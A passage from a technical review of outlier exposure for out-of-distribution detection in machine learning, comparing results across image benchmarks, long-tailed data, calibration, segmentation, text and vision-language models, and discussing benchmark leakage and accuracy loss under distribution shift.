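| EfficientNet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 70.8 |

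Supervision adaptation beat ordinary training in seven of eight cases, while OE did worse in seven of eight. The outliers may not explain supervision adaptation's gains, because label smoothing alone, with no outliers, reached 78.8% on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18 and 72.8% with VGG19, about the same as full supervision adaptation. Label smoothing did not help the other two networks. The comparison may also not be with standard OE, because Zhao and colleagues describe their OE baseline as a ranking loss, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for density models, not classifiers.

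Their parameter sweeps show a clear trade-off between accuracy and detection. Accuracy generally exceeded that of ordinary training when α was 0.1 or 0.2, while detection peaked at around 0.5. Detection generally improved as the share of outliers rose from 0% to 10%, but 5% was enough for high AUROC. These sweeps used the test data, so they suggest a range of values to try but not a way to choose among them. The OOD test sets also include leftover images from the collection that supplied the training outliers, which makes the detection results look better than they would on new kinds of outlier.

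### Weight averaging

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints (saved versions of a network) often improves accuracy and adds no computation at test time. Trainable weight averaging (TWA) learns how much of each checkpoint to use. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) tested TWA on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, using 300K Random Images as the outliers.

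They also propose a correction based on singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple components of decreasing size. Earlier work suggested that the largest component can contribute more to overconfidence on outliers than to classification. TWA has to scale this component together with the rest of the checkpoint, so the correction gives it a separate coefficient that training can use to shrink it. This worked best in the final layer.

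The AUROCs below use MSP and are averages over house numbers, textures and scenes (%):

| Method | Accuracy, no OE | Accuracy, OE | AUROC, no OE | AUROC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.94 | 73.94 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| TWA | 72.55 | 69.94 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| TWA with correction | 75.04 | 72.69 | 76.2 | 78.9 |

Plain averaging works poorly with OE here, giving the lowest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. The corrected version detects outliers best, but OE lowers its accuracy by 2.4 points. Without OE, the corrected version detects outliers almost as well as fine-tuning with OE and is more accurate, so it may be the better choice if accuracy matters most.

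The fine-tuning accuracy is the same to two decimals with and without OE. Shinohara and Aizawa may have reused one number for both, so the table is weak evidence that OE doesn't reduce accuracy under fine-tuning. They don't report variation between runs and didn't test near-OOD images.

### Rare classes

Real datasets are often long-tailed, meaning that a few classes have many examples and most have few. The usual long-tailed benchmark versions of CIFAR keep 100 times as many training images of the most common class as of the rarest, so the CIFAR-10 version has 5,000 images of airplanes and 50 of trucks.

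OE works much less well on long-tailed data. Wang and colleagues found that its average AUROC fell from 96.7% on balanced CIFAR-10 to 89.9% on the long-tailed version. With the detector set to catch 95% of outliers, the share of ID images it wrongly flagged rose from 14.6% to 34.8%. Images of rare classes overlapped heavily with outliers in the network's feature space, while images of common classes stayed separate from them.

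Even an ideal classifier would have this problem, because its confidence depends on the density ratio between outliers and ID data. Suppose a typical airplane image is 100 times as common in the ID data as among the outliers. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the classifier gives it a top probability of 0.996. A truck image that is just as common among the outliers, but 100 times rarer in the ID data, gets only 0.70.

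Shin and Chung (2024), in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*, measured the effect on rare classes directly. They tested networks trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD set. "Rare" means the third of classes with the fewest training images, and "flagged" is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers (%):

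| Training | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, rare | Flagged, all | Flagged, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.7 | 51.3 | 61.5 | 80.2 |
| Cross-entropy with OE | 74.9 | 57.6 | 15.7 | 25.6 |
| Logit adjustment | 77.3 | 64.2 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Logit adjustment with OE | 75.3 | 57.9 | 17.9 | 28.5 |
| PASCL | 76.5 | 62.8 | 13.4 | 18.4 |
| RNA | 78.7 | 66.9 | 10.9 | 15.3 |

Logit adjustment adds the log of each class's share of the training data to its logit during training, which makes the network give rare classes a larger margin. PASCL is Wang and colleagues' method, and RNA is Shin and Chung's own.

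OE raised accuracy on rare classes under plain cross-entropy but cut it by six points under logit adjustment. The gradient suggests why. If $w_c$ holds the final-layer weights of class $c$ and $f(x)$ is the feature vector, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[f(x)\,(p_c - \mathbb{1}[y=c])\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[f(x)\left(p_c - \frac{1}{K}\right)\right]$$

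Suppose the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.01 on outliers. The uniform target of 0.1 is higher, so each step pulls the truck weights towards the outliers' features with a strength of 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. Real trucks make up 0.4% of the labelled images, so their pull is at most 0.004, about eleven times weaker. The outliers' pull fades as the network's predictions on them become uniform.

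With plain cross-entropy, the pull from outlier exposure (OE) probably helps by offsetting the network's bias towards common classes. Logit adjustment already corrects that bias more precisely, and adding OE disturbs the correction.

The false alarms do less harm than they seem to, because many fall on images that the classifier gets wrong. Across the six OOD sets of Wang and colleagues, OE flagged about 35% of the ID images. The classifier's accuracy was 74% on all the ID images and 87% on those not flagged, so it was right on only about 48% of the flagged ones. But flagging rare classes so often is still a serious fault if the system was built to recognise them, as with rare diseases.

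### Remedies for rare classes

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform target with the class frequencies when classes are unbalanced, though they didn't need to in their own tests. This removes the pull on rare classes, but it can change which class the ideal classifier predicts. For example, suppose an image is a truck with probability 0.55 and an airplane with probability 0.45, and λ times the density ratio is 0.5. With the uniform target, the ideal classifier gives "truck" 0.40 and "airplane" 0.33. With the class frequencies of long-tailed CIFAR-10 as the target, it gives them 0.37 and 0.43, so it predicts an airplane.

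PASCL keeps the uniform target and adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the features of images from the same rare class and pushes them away from those of outliers and other rare classes. The loss leaves out the common classes, which are already well separated, and doesn't pull outliers together, since they have little in common. Averaged over six OOD sets, PASCL improved on OE's AUROC by only 1.2 points on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose by 3.2 and 4.1 points, but on CIFAR-100 most of the gain came from the fine-tuning stage with logit adjustment.

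Representation norm amplification (RNA) leaves outliers out of the loss. It trains on ID data with logit adjustment and an extra term that lengthens the ID feature vectors. Outliers pass through the network only to influence the batch normalisation statistics, which leaves them with shorter feature vectors, and the detector uses vector length as its score. RNA had the best accuracy in the table even though its batch normalisation statistics mixed ID data with outliers, which is further evidence that this mixing does little harm to classification.

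Many later methods use an extra class for outliers. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, attribute this to a uniform target being a poor fit for long-tailed data. The gradient supports this, because with an extra class the target probability of "truck" on an outlier is 0, so nothing pulls the truck weights towards outliers. One such method, EAT, uses several outlier classes and an ensemble, and pastes images of rare classes into other pictures to give the rare classes more varied backgrounds. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that its method, PATT, beat EAT on long-tailed CIFAR-100 by 1.8 points of AUROC and 3.9 points of accuracy.

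Outliers can also be mistaken for common classes, so separating them from rare classes isn't enough. Feng and colleagues rank candidate outliers by the total probability that the network gives to rare classes. They divide the candidates into those that resemble rare classes, those that resemble common classes, and those in between, and train on all three kinds. For medical images, *MARVEL* (2026) uses a separate part of the model for detection, so that detection interferes less with classification.

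The most important step for a practitioner is to report accuracy and false alarms for each class, because the average over all classes can improve while results on rare classes get worse.

### Calibration

Hendrycks and colleagues report that OE improves calibration. They group predictions by confidence, about 100 to a group, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error summarises these gaps. All the networks had temperature scaling, tuned on held-out ID data (%):

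| ID data | Ordinary network | OE | OE with rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Half of the test inputs were OOD, and every prediction on those counted as wrong, so the figures mostly measure how low a network's confidence is on outliers. Suppose a ten-class network is perfectly calibrated on ID data and gives every outlier the lowest possible confidence, 0.1. Its RMS error is 7.1%, all from the outliers. If its confidence on ID data were off by 5 points throughout, the error would rise only to 7.9%. Rescaling confidence so that 1/K becomes 0, as in the last column, removes the part of the error that no softmax classifier can avoid.

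On CIFAR-10, the same paper gives calibration errors of 9.50% for fine-tuning and 6.15% for training from scratch. These are identical to its false-alarm rates, so they are probably a copying error.

In Shin and Chung's figures for long-tailed CIFAR-10, OE appears to make the network underconfident on ID data. The ordinary network had an average confidence of 93.5% and an accuracy of 72.7%, so it was overconfident by 21 points. With OE, confidence fell to 65.0% and accuracy was 74.9%, so the network was underconfident by 10 points. On rare classes, the ordinary network was overconfident by 39 points and the OE network was underconfident by 11. OE brought confidence closer to accuracy here only because the ordinary network was so overconfident, and it could worsen the calibration of a network that starts out well calibrated.

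The theory also predicts underconfidence. The ideal OE prediction is calibrated for a stream with λ randomly labelled outliers for every ID input. At λ = 0.5, a third of the inputs would be outliers. If nearly all inputs are familiar, the confidence is too low wherever the ID data and the outliers overlap.

Anyone who reads the outputs as probabilities should therefore fit a new temperature on held-out ID data after OE. Correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1, which also raises confidence on outliers, so the detector should keep using the original score. The classifier should report the adjusted probabilities only for inputs the detector accepts.

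## Testing whether the training worked

Outlier training can look successful for reasons unrelated to recognising unfamiliar inputs. The test data may share classes with the training outliers, or the ordinary classifier used for comparison may have been given a poor score. In tests that avoid both problems, outlier exposure (OE) still clearly improves results on CIFAR-10, and on other data when the test images resemble the training outliers. When the images are plainly different, an ordinary classifier with a good score often does better.

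### A test procedure

1. Split the outliers into training, validation and test sets with no classes in common. Take the test set from a different source too if possible, because images from one source share cues that have nothing to do with their classes.
2. Use both near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, and report each dataset separately as well as the averages.
3. Train an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and data augmentation. If OE is a fine-tuning stage, give the ordinary classifier the same extra epochs on ID data.
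4. Try several post-hoc scores, which work on an already trained network, and choose between them on the validation outliers. Include the maximum logit and a score based on distances between features.
5. Train every model with at least three random seeds and report the variation.
6. Give ID accuracy beside every detection figure.

Zhang and colleagues built most of this into OpenOOD v1.5. For the CIFAR models, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR, leaving 597 as training outliers. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 Places365 test images that overlapped with CIFAR's classes. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 ImageNet classes as training outliers. They used separate validation outliers for scores with adjustable settings, and averaged the CIFAR and ImageNet-200 results over three training runs.

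Repeat runs matter because some results vary a lot between runs. OE's AUROC on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a gain of one or two points there from a single run would be weak evidence of improvement.

### Tests that leaked

The first version of OpenOOD used training outliers whose classes overlapped with those of the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

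Other researchers trained or tuned their methods on the OOD test data itself. Zhang and colleagues cite as examples the papers that introduced ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input, and OpenGAN, which trains a generative adversarial network on the classifier's features. With separate validation data, both had a lower AUROC than MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets (82.9% for ODIN and 53.7% for OpenGAN, compared with 88.0% for MSP). The networks and test sets also differed from those in the original papers, so leakage may not be the only reason for these poor results.

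Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice.

### Outlier exposure on OpenOOD

The table compares OE with MSP on an ordinary network, and with whichever of 20 post-hoc scores did best on that network (AUROC, %):

| ID data and OOD group | Ordinary network, MSP | Ordinary network, best score | OE |
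|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0 | 90.6 (KNN) | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7 | 93.5 (ViM) | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3 | 81.1 (maximum logit) | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8 | 82.9 (RMDS) | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.3 | 83.7 (temperature scaling) | 84.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.1 | 93.9 (ASH) | 89.0 |

KNN and RMDS measure distances between features, and ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that ID data rarely uses.

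OE beats MSP on five of the six results and beats the best post-hoc score on four. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets, it trails the best post-hoc score by almost five points and trails MSP by more than the variation between runs can explain. Even on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets, where OE does well, LogitNorm reached 96.7% without using any outliers.

The middle column somewhat overstates how well the ordinary network does, because it uses the test results to pick a different score for each row. ASH, which does best on ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets, reaches only 75.3% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets. KNN and ASH can also take far more computation at test time than MSP, which matters if the detector has to run on every input.

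The other methods gained much less from the same outliers. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, MCD reached 91.0%, UDG 89.9% and MixOE 88.7%. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, MixOE (81.0%) was slightly better than MSP, but MCD (77.1%) and UDG (78.0%) were worse. UDG did especially badly on ImageNet-200, with 74.3% on near-OOD images and 82.1% on far-OOD ones, which is consistent with its large loss of accuracy there.

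Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test data resembles them. They give the CIFAR-100 result as an example, where one of the two near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet, closely resembles the 597 classes of training outliers. Both consist of ImageNet photographs.

On the same benchmark, Wan and colleagues' OE model for CIFAR-100 also averaged an AUROC of 88.3% on the near-OOD sets, but it reached only 76.7% on CIFAR-10. The average covers two datasets, so the AUROC on the other, Tiny ImageNet, must have been about 99.9%. The model detected almost every Tiny ImageNet photograph, but did no better on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary network averages across both sets.

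Such a high figure suggests that the network learned to recognise ImageNet photographs in general, perhaps from how they look when shrunk to CIFAR's size. Keeping the classes apart does not prevent this.

The gain on CIFAR-10 is more convincing. OE averaged 94.8% across Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, so even with a perfect score on Tiny ImageNet, it must have scored at least 89.6% on CIFAR-100, which is higher than MSP's average for the two sets.

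### ImageNet-1K

OpenOOD does not test outlier training on the full ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues explain that suitable outliers that do not overlap with the test data are hard to find, and that no method of this kind had yet succeeded at that scale. One of the near-OOD test sets, SSB-hard, alone covers 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the most obvious source of outliers.

Later experiments at this scale have not supported plain OE. In Wang, Vaze and Han's tests, it barely helped with one set of outliers and hurt performance with the other. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it did worse than a feature-distance score that uses no outliers. Shen and colleagues' own method, RecOE, beat both, so outliers can be useful on ImageNet-1K with a different loss.

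Better data augmentation is another alternative worth testing. AugMix trains on blends of several altered versions of each image. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K, combining it with ASH raised near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest of any method. AugMix also slightly improved accuracy and needs no outliers.

### Diseased apple leaves

Applied studies can show whether the gains extend beyond the usual benchmarks. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) used 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, sorted into four disease classes and one healthy class. The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet classification.

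The outliers came from ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. Shah used 1,600 for training and 400 for validation. The test sets contained cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near-OOD set (AUROC, %):

| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | None | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
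| Cross-entropy, energy | None | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | None | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| OE, MSP | 1,600 images | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy margins | 1,600 images | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class | 1,600 images | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, stayed between 92.3% and 94.4% for all of these methods.

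OE did much better than MSP, which did worse than guessing on cars and flowers. But much of the improvement on flowers is possible without outliers. Scoring each image by its distance to its five nearest training images in the ordinary network's feature space gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers, almost as high as OE's. At the threshold that accepts 95% of leaves, OE with MSP still missed 84.7% of flowers, while energy training missed 21.2%.

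Comparing the extra class with OE and energy training seems fair, because all three used the same 1,600 images and treated every one as an outlier. The extra class clearly outperformed both. Shah nevertheless recommends energy training and treats the extra class as an upper bound, on the grounds that it had labelled outliers. The extra-class model also used yes-or-no outputs and started again from the ImageNet weights, which may explain part of its advantage.

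The study reports no repeat runs, and it gives two different AUROCs for MSP on flowers, 41.5% in the main table and 58% in the text. The training and test datasets are separate, but ImageNet-O may still contain flowers. For most methods, cars were also about as hard to detect as flowers, so images that seem far-OOD to a person may not be far-OOD for the network.

The practical findings are probably more general. With a high learning rate and a large λ, OE made the network's predictions nearly uniform on the leaves as well as the outliers. Training with OE from the start did not converge reliably on about 10,000 images, although on CIFAR-10 Hendrycks and colleagues had found it better than fine-tuning. Shah got stable results by fine-tuning the ordinary classifier with a low learning rate and a warm-up period on classification. For energy training, Shah set the margins using the ordinary network's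 median energies on validation leaves and validation outliers.

### Time series

In the largest of these applied tests, OE made near-OOD detection worse. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) used 158 datasets from two archives: UCR, whose series have one channel, such as a single heart signal, and UEA, whose series have several. Each dataset in turn supplied the ID data, and the others in its archive supplied the OOD data. Datasets of the same type, such as two sets of heart recordings, counted as near-OOD for each other, and datasets of different types counted as far-OOD.

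To prevent leakage, they took the training outliers for near-OOD tests from the far-OOD group, and the other way round. The table shows the percentage of near-OOD series missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID series:

| Training | Score | UCR | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| OE | MSP | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| HyperTF, no outliers | Mahalanobis++ | 12.9 | 6.1 |
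| HyperTF with outliers | Mahalanobis++ | 12.6 | 4.9 |

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an input's features to the class averages, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Mahalanobis++ first scales every feature vector to the same length. HyperTF is Lunardi and colleagues' own method, which learns from both the signal and its frequencies. Its outlier loss pulls two altered copies of the same outlier together in feature space and pushes them away from other outliers and from ID data, rather than using OE's uniform target.

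Changing the score from MSP to Mahalanobis cut the missed share by 51 points on UCR and 44 on UEA, without outliers or retraining. OE with MSP increased the missed share on both. The comparison has no Mahalanobis result for the OE networks, so this increase doesn't prove that OE damaged the features. MSP may instead be a poor score for these networks. Even on networks trained with HyperTF and outliers, MSP had an AUROC of 46.9% on UEA's near-OOD data, while Mahalanobis++ reached 98.2%.

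Training with outliers improved HyperTF little in most tests, but on UEA's far-OOD data it raised the missed share from 3.3% to 4.2%. The training outliers for that test came from the smaller near-OOD group. Blending them with ID series, as MixOE does, lowered the missed share to 3.0%, which suggests that the outliers were not varied enough.

The benchmark has weaknesses of its own. Lunardi and colleagues stretch or shrink every OOD series to the length of the ID series, and copy channels if there are too few. Both steps can leave traces that make the OOD series easier to detect.

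Some near-OOD data also isn't unfamiliar. Two of the UCR datasets, FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, contain the same classes and differ only in the size of their training sets, yet each counts as near-OOD for the other. A few such pairs should not change the ranking of the methods, but they make the near-OOD figures look worse than they should.

### Obstacles on the road

Outlier training gave some of its clearest gains in segmentation, where the detector has to find an unknown object within a familiar scene. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) started with networks that label every pixel in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They took their outliers from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and removed images containing people, cars and other Cityscapes classes.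 This left 46,751 images, and each epoch mixed 297 of them with the 2,975 street scenes.

Despite its title, the paper uses OE's uniform cross-entropy as the outlier loss, not the entropy itself. For the main network, DeepLabv3+, the outlier term had nine times the weight of the ID term, whereas it had half the weight of the ID term in Hendrycks and colleagues' image experiments. Each pixel's OOD score was the entropy of its prediction.

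One test set, LostAndFound, has 1,203 street scenes with real obstacles on the road. The other, from the Fishyscapes benchmark, has 30 Cityscapes images with objects pasted in. Only about 1% of the pixels in each belong to unknown objects, so the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is more informative than AUROC. "Flagged" is the share of ID pixels wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD pixels (%):

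| Network and test set | AUPR before | AUPR after | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, LostAndFound | 46 | 76 | 35 | 9 |
| DeepLabv3+, Fishyscapes | 28 | 81 | 18 | 5 |
| DualGCN, LostAndFound | 36 | 51 | 30 | 12 |
| DualGCN, Fishyscapes | 7 | 38 | 46 | 21 |

The gains also hold in comparisons with better scores. The best of these had an AUPR of 55% on each test set when applied to a DeepLabv3+ that had not been trained on outliers. Performance on familiar objects fell more for DualGCN, the weaker network. Its mean intersection over union, the standard measure of how well predicted regions match the true ones, fell from 0.80 to 0.76, while that of DeepLabv3+ fell from 0.90 to 0.89.

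The LostAndFound result is the stronger evidence, because the Fishyscapes objects come from Pascal VOC, another photograph collection, whose classes all appear in COCO. OpenOOD's rules would forbid this overlap, even though the datasets are separate. Variety in the outliers seems to matter here too. When Chan and colleagues tried the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes as outliers, the training did not generalise to either test set.

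For a driver-assistance system, the number of whole obstacles missed matters more than the number of pixels. Chan and colleagues added a second step, a small logistic regression that uses the size, shape and uncertainty of each flagged region to discard likely false alarms. They report 52% fewer errors on LostAndFound, counting both missed obstacles and false alarms:

| Network | Errors without the second step | Errors with the second step |
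|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeepLabv3+ | 1,242 | 714 |
| DeepLabv3+ with outlier training | 940 | 598 |

The second step accounts for most of the reduction. On its own it removes 528 errors, while outlier training on its own removes 302. Adding outlier training to the second step removes another 116. The regression also had the advantage of learning from other obstacles in the LostAndFound test set, because Chan and colleagues fitted it there by cross-validation.

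### Text with varying amounts of outlier data

Training can require very little outlier data when the unfamiliar texts are easy to recognise. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AP-OOD* on models that summarise or translate. These models have no fixed list of classes, so the method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate detector on the model's internal vectors, with one vector for each token (a word or part of a word).

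Simpler detectors average the vectors over the whole text, which can hide a few unusual tokens. AP-OOD learns how to weight the tokens and computes a squared distance $d^2$ from typical ID text. With outliers, the losses are

$$\text{ID text: } d^2 \qquad\qquad \text{outliers: } -\lambda \log\left(1 - e^{-d^2}\right)$$

An outlier at $d^2 = 0.1$ adds 2.35λ to the loss, while one at $d^2 = 3$ adds only 0.05λ, so training mostly moves outliers that look too much like in-distribution text.

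The summarisation model had trained on BBC news articles, and the outliers were general web text. When set to accept 95% of ID texts, the detector missed an average of 4.7% of OOD texts without outliers and 0.1% with 10,000 outliers. Most of the improvement came on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the texts most like the ID data, where the share missed fell from 12.9% to 0.05%. For Reddit posts and casual dialogues, eight outliers were enough for nearly perfect detection. A simple classifier that separates ID text from outliers missed only 1.0% on average with the same 10,000 outliers, so the outlier data accounted for much of the improvement.

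The zero-outlier result isn't entirely free of outliers, because Hofmann and colleagues used a sample of the web text to choose the detector's settings.

Results for English-to-French translation were much less even. The detector trained on 100,000 outliers from a web collection, and the table shows the percentage of OOD texts missed:

| OOD text | No outliers | 100,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1 | 11.6 |
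| Film subtitles | 66.4 | 29.3 |
| News, 2014 test set | 95.1 | 63.2 |
| Information technology | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Medical | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| Law | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Average over all eight sets | 75.3 | 49.4 |

The average improved by 26 points, but detection of medical and legal text got worse at this threshold, so a hospital that relied on the average would have chosen the worse detector for its purposes. On medical text, AUROC rose slightly, from 80.2% to 81.3%, because the scores were better ordered overall, even though more of the hardest texts went undetected. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the choice of outliers determines the detector's boundary, which may not suit the texts it is later used on.

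### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images paired with text and can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names, without training on labelled examples of those classes. *OOD* has a different meaning for these models. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), an image is OOD for CLIP if it fits none of the names the user supplies, whether or not CLIP saw similar images during training.

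Such a model may be a better starting point than outlier training. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ImageNet classifier that uses the same type of network. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 with a simple classification layer beat the ImageNet classifier in every comparison. DINOv2 is an image model trained without labels.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adapts outlier exposure to CLIP by using words instead of images. The method adds the names of outlier classes to the candidate labels and treats a good match with one of them as a sign that the image is OOD. It achieved a higher AUROC than earlier methods at separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, without training on either dataset. But the added names were those of the OOD test classes. The method is therefore useful if an operator knows which unwanted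 inputs to expect, but the experiment does not test whether it detects unexpected ones.

Other methods use negative labels, which are words unrelated to the ID classes. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives results for one such method, NegLabel, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. NegLabel's AUROC averaged 94.8% over four OOD sets, with scores from 90.6% on textures to 99.7% on nature photographs. These methods do not change CLIP's weights, so their success is weak evidence about whether training CLIP on outlier images would help.

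The quality of the outlier information still matters. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) proposes a method that uses only in-distribution data, and criticises earlier methods for relying heavily on good auxiliary data and carefully chosen negative labels.

Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a particular set of classes by tuning the text inputs that represent them. This improves detection on the data used for tuning, but *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detection gets much worse when the ID images come from classes or styles absent from that data.

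## Why the gains can fail under natural shifts

In almost all the tests so far, the images of known classes came from the same collection as the training images. A deployed classifier also receives images of these classes taken under new conditions, such as a different camera, hospital or season. Outlier training can then fail in two ways.

The detector may accept new classes as familiar if the network learned to recognise the style of the training outliers rather than their subjects, because images of a new class taken with the same camera as the known ones may lack that style. Outlier training can also cause errors on known classes. The detector may flag a truck from a known class only because the picture comes from an unusual camera, or the classifier may call it a ship. Tests that use only new classes can't reveal these errors.

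### Accuracy after a change of conditions

Li and colleagues tested directly how outlier exposure (OE) affects known classes under new conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without OE, for 100 epochs and with three random seeds each. The outliers were TIN-597, the 597 ImageNet classes that OpenOOD supplies for training, and the outlier weight λ was 0.5. They then measured accuracy on three sets of shifted images:

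- STL-10 contains photographs of nine of the CIFAR-10 classes. Li and colleagues left out its tenth class, monkeys, which CIFAR-10 lacks.
- CINIC-10 combines the CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes.
- CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression.

Outlier exposure (OE) lowered accuracy by more than 10 points across these sets. In the same experiment, it improved the detection of new classes on most of the six out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. It did not help on MNIST, which Li and colleagues think is probably because handwritten digits differ so much from natural photographs.

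The usual accuracy check would not have revealed a loss of this size. Using the same type of network and the same outliers and settings, Zhang and colleagues found that OE lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues describe the loss on ordinary images in their own runs as significant too, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so lower confidence alone can't explain the fall. On at least a tenth of the shifted images, the predicted class must have changed from right to wrong. Scores that don't require retraining the network carry less of this risk. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares several methods that adjust a network's activations at test time, and on average they left accuracy on CIFAR-10-C roughly unchanged.

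Li and colleagues used one type of network, one in-distribution dataset and one outlier collection, so the size of the drop in accuracy may differ in other settings. In Shah's apple-leaf study, outlier exposure did not reduce accuracy, but the test leaves came from the same collection as the training leaves, so the study doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result.

### Image source as a possible cause

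TIN-597, STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, whereas CIFAR-10 comes from 80 Million Tiny Images. During training, every ImageNet photograph had a uniform target and every CIFAR-10 image had a class label. The network could therefore reduce both parts of the loss by learning to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs. It would then treat an STL-10 truck much like an outlier, even though truck is one of the classes it was trained on.

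This explanation is an inference that Li and colleagues did not test. It fits the finding that OE models trained on TIN-597 detect Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues that models trained with outliers tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets.

The image source cannot explain all of the lost accuracy, because accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are damaged copies of CIFAR-10's own test images and share no source with the outliers. The cause there may be related, though. Blur, pixelation and compression change the same fine detail that could reveal an image's source, so a network that relies on such detail might mistake a blurred CIFAR-10 truck for an outlier.

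Repeating the experiment with 300K Random Images as the outliers would help separate these causes. Those images come from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, so the classifier would no longer be trained to give uniform predictions on images that look like ImageNet. If accuracy recovered on STL-10 but not on CIFAR-10-C, the image source would explain the loss on STL-10, but the loss on CIFAR-10-C would have another cause. Reporting results on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 separately would also help, because the CIFAR-10 images in that dataset dilute any effect of the image source.

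### How the right class loses its lead

In theory, OE never changes the predicted class, but the right class's lead can become very small. For a clean label and $K$ classes, the ideal gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

$$z_y - z_k = \log\left(1 + \frac{K}{\lambda r}\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of times more common the input is among the outliers than in the ID data. With ten classes and λ = 0.5:

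| Density ratio r | Right class | Each other class | Logit gap | Extra loss for a uniform prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.0005 | 7.6 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.033 | 3.0 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.102 | 0.0998 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last column shows how much the expected loss rises, per ID input, if the network ignores the class and gives every class a probability of 0.1. Under plain cross-entropy, the rise is 2.30 for every input. At $r$ = 100 it is 0.08, about 27 times smaller, so training puts little pressure on the network to preserve the class information there.

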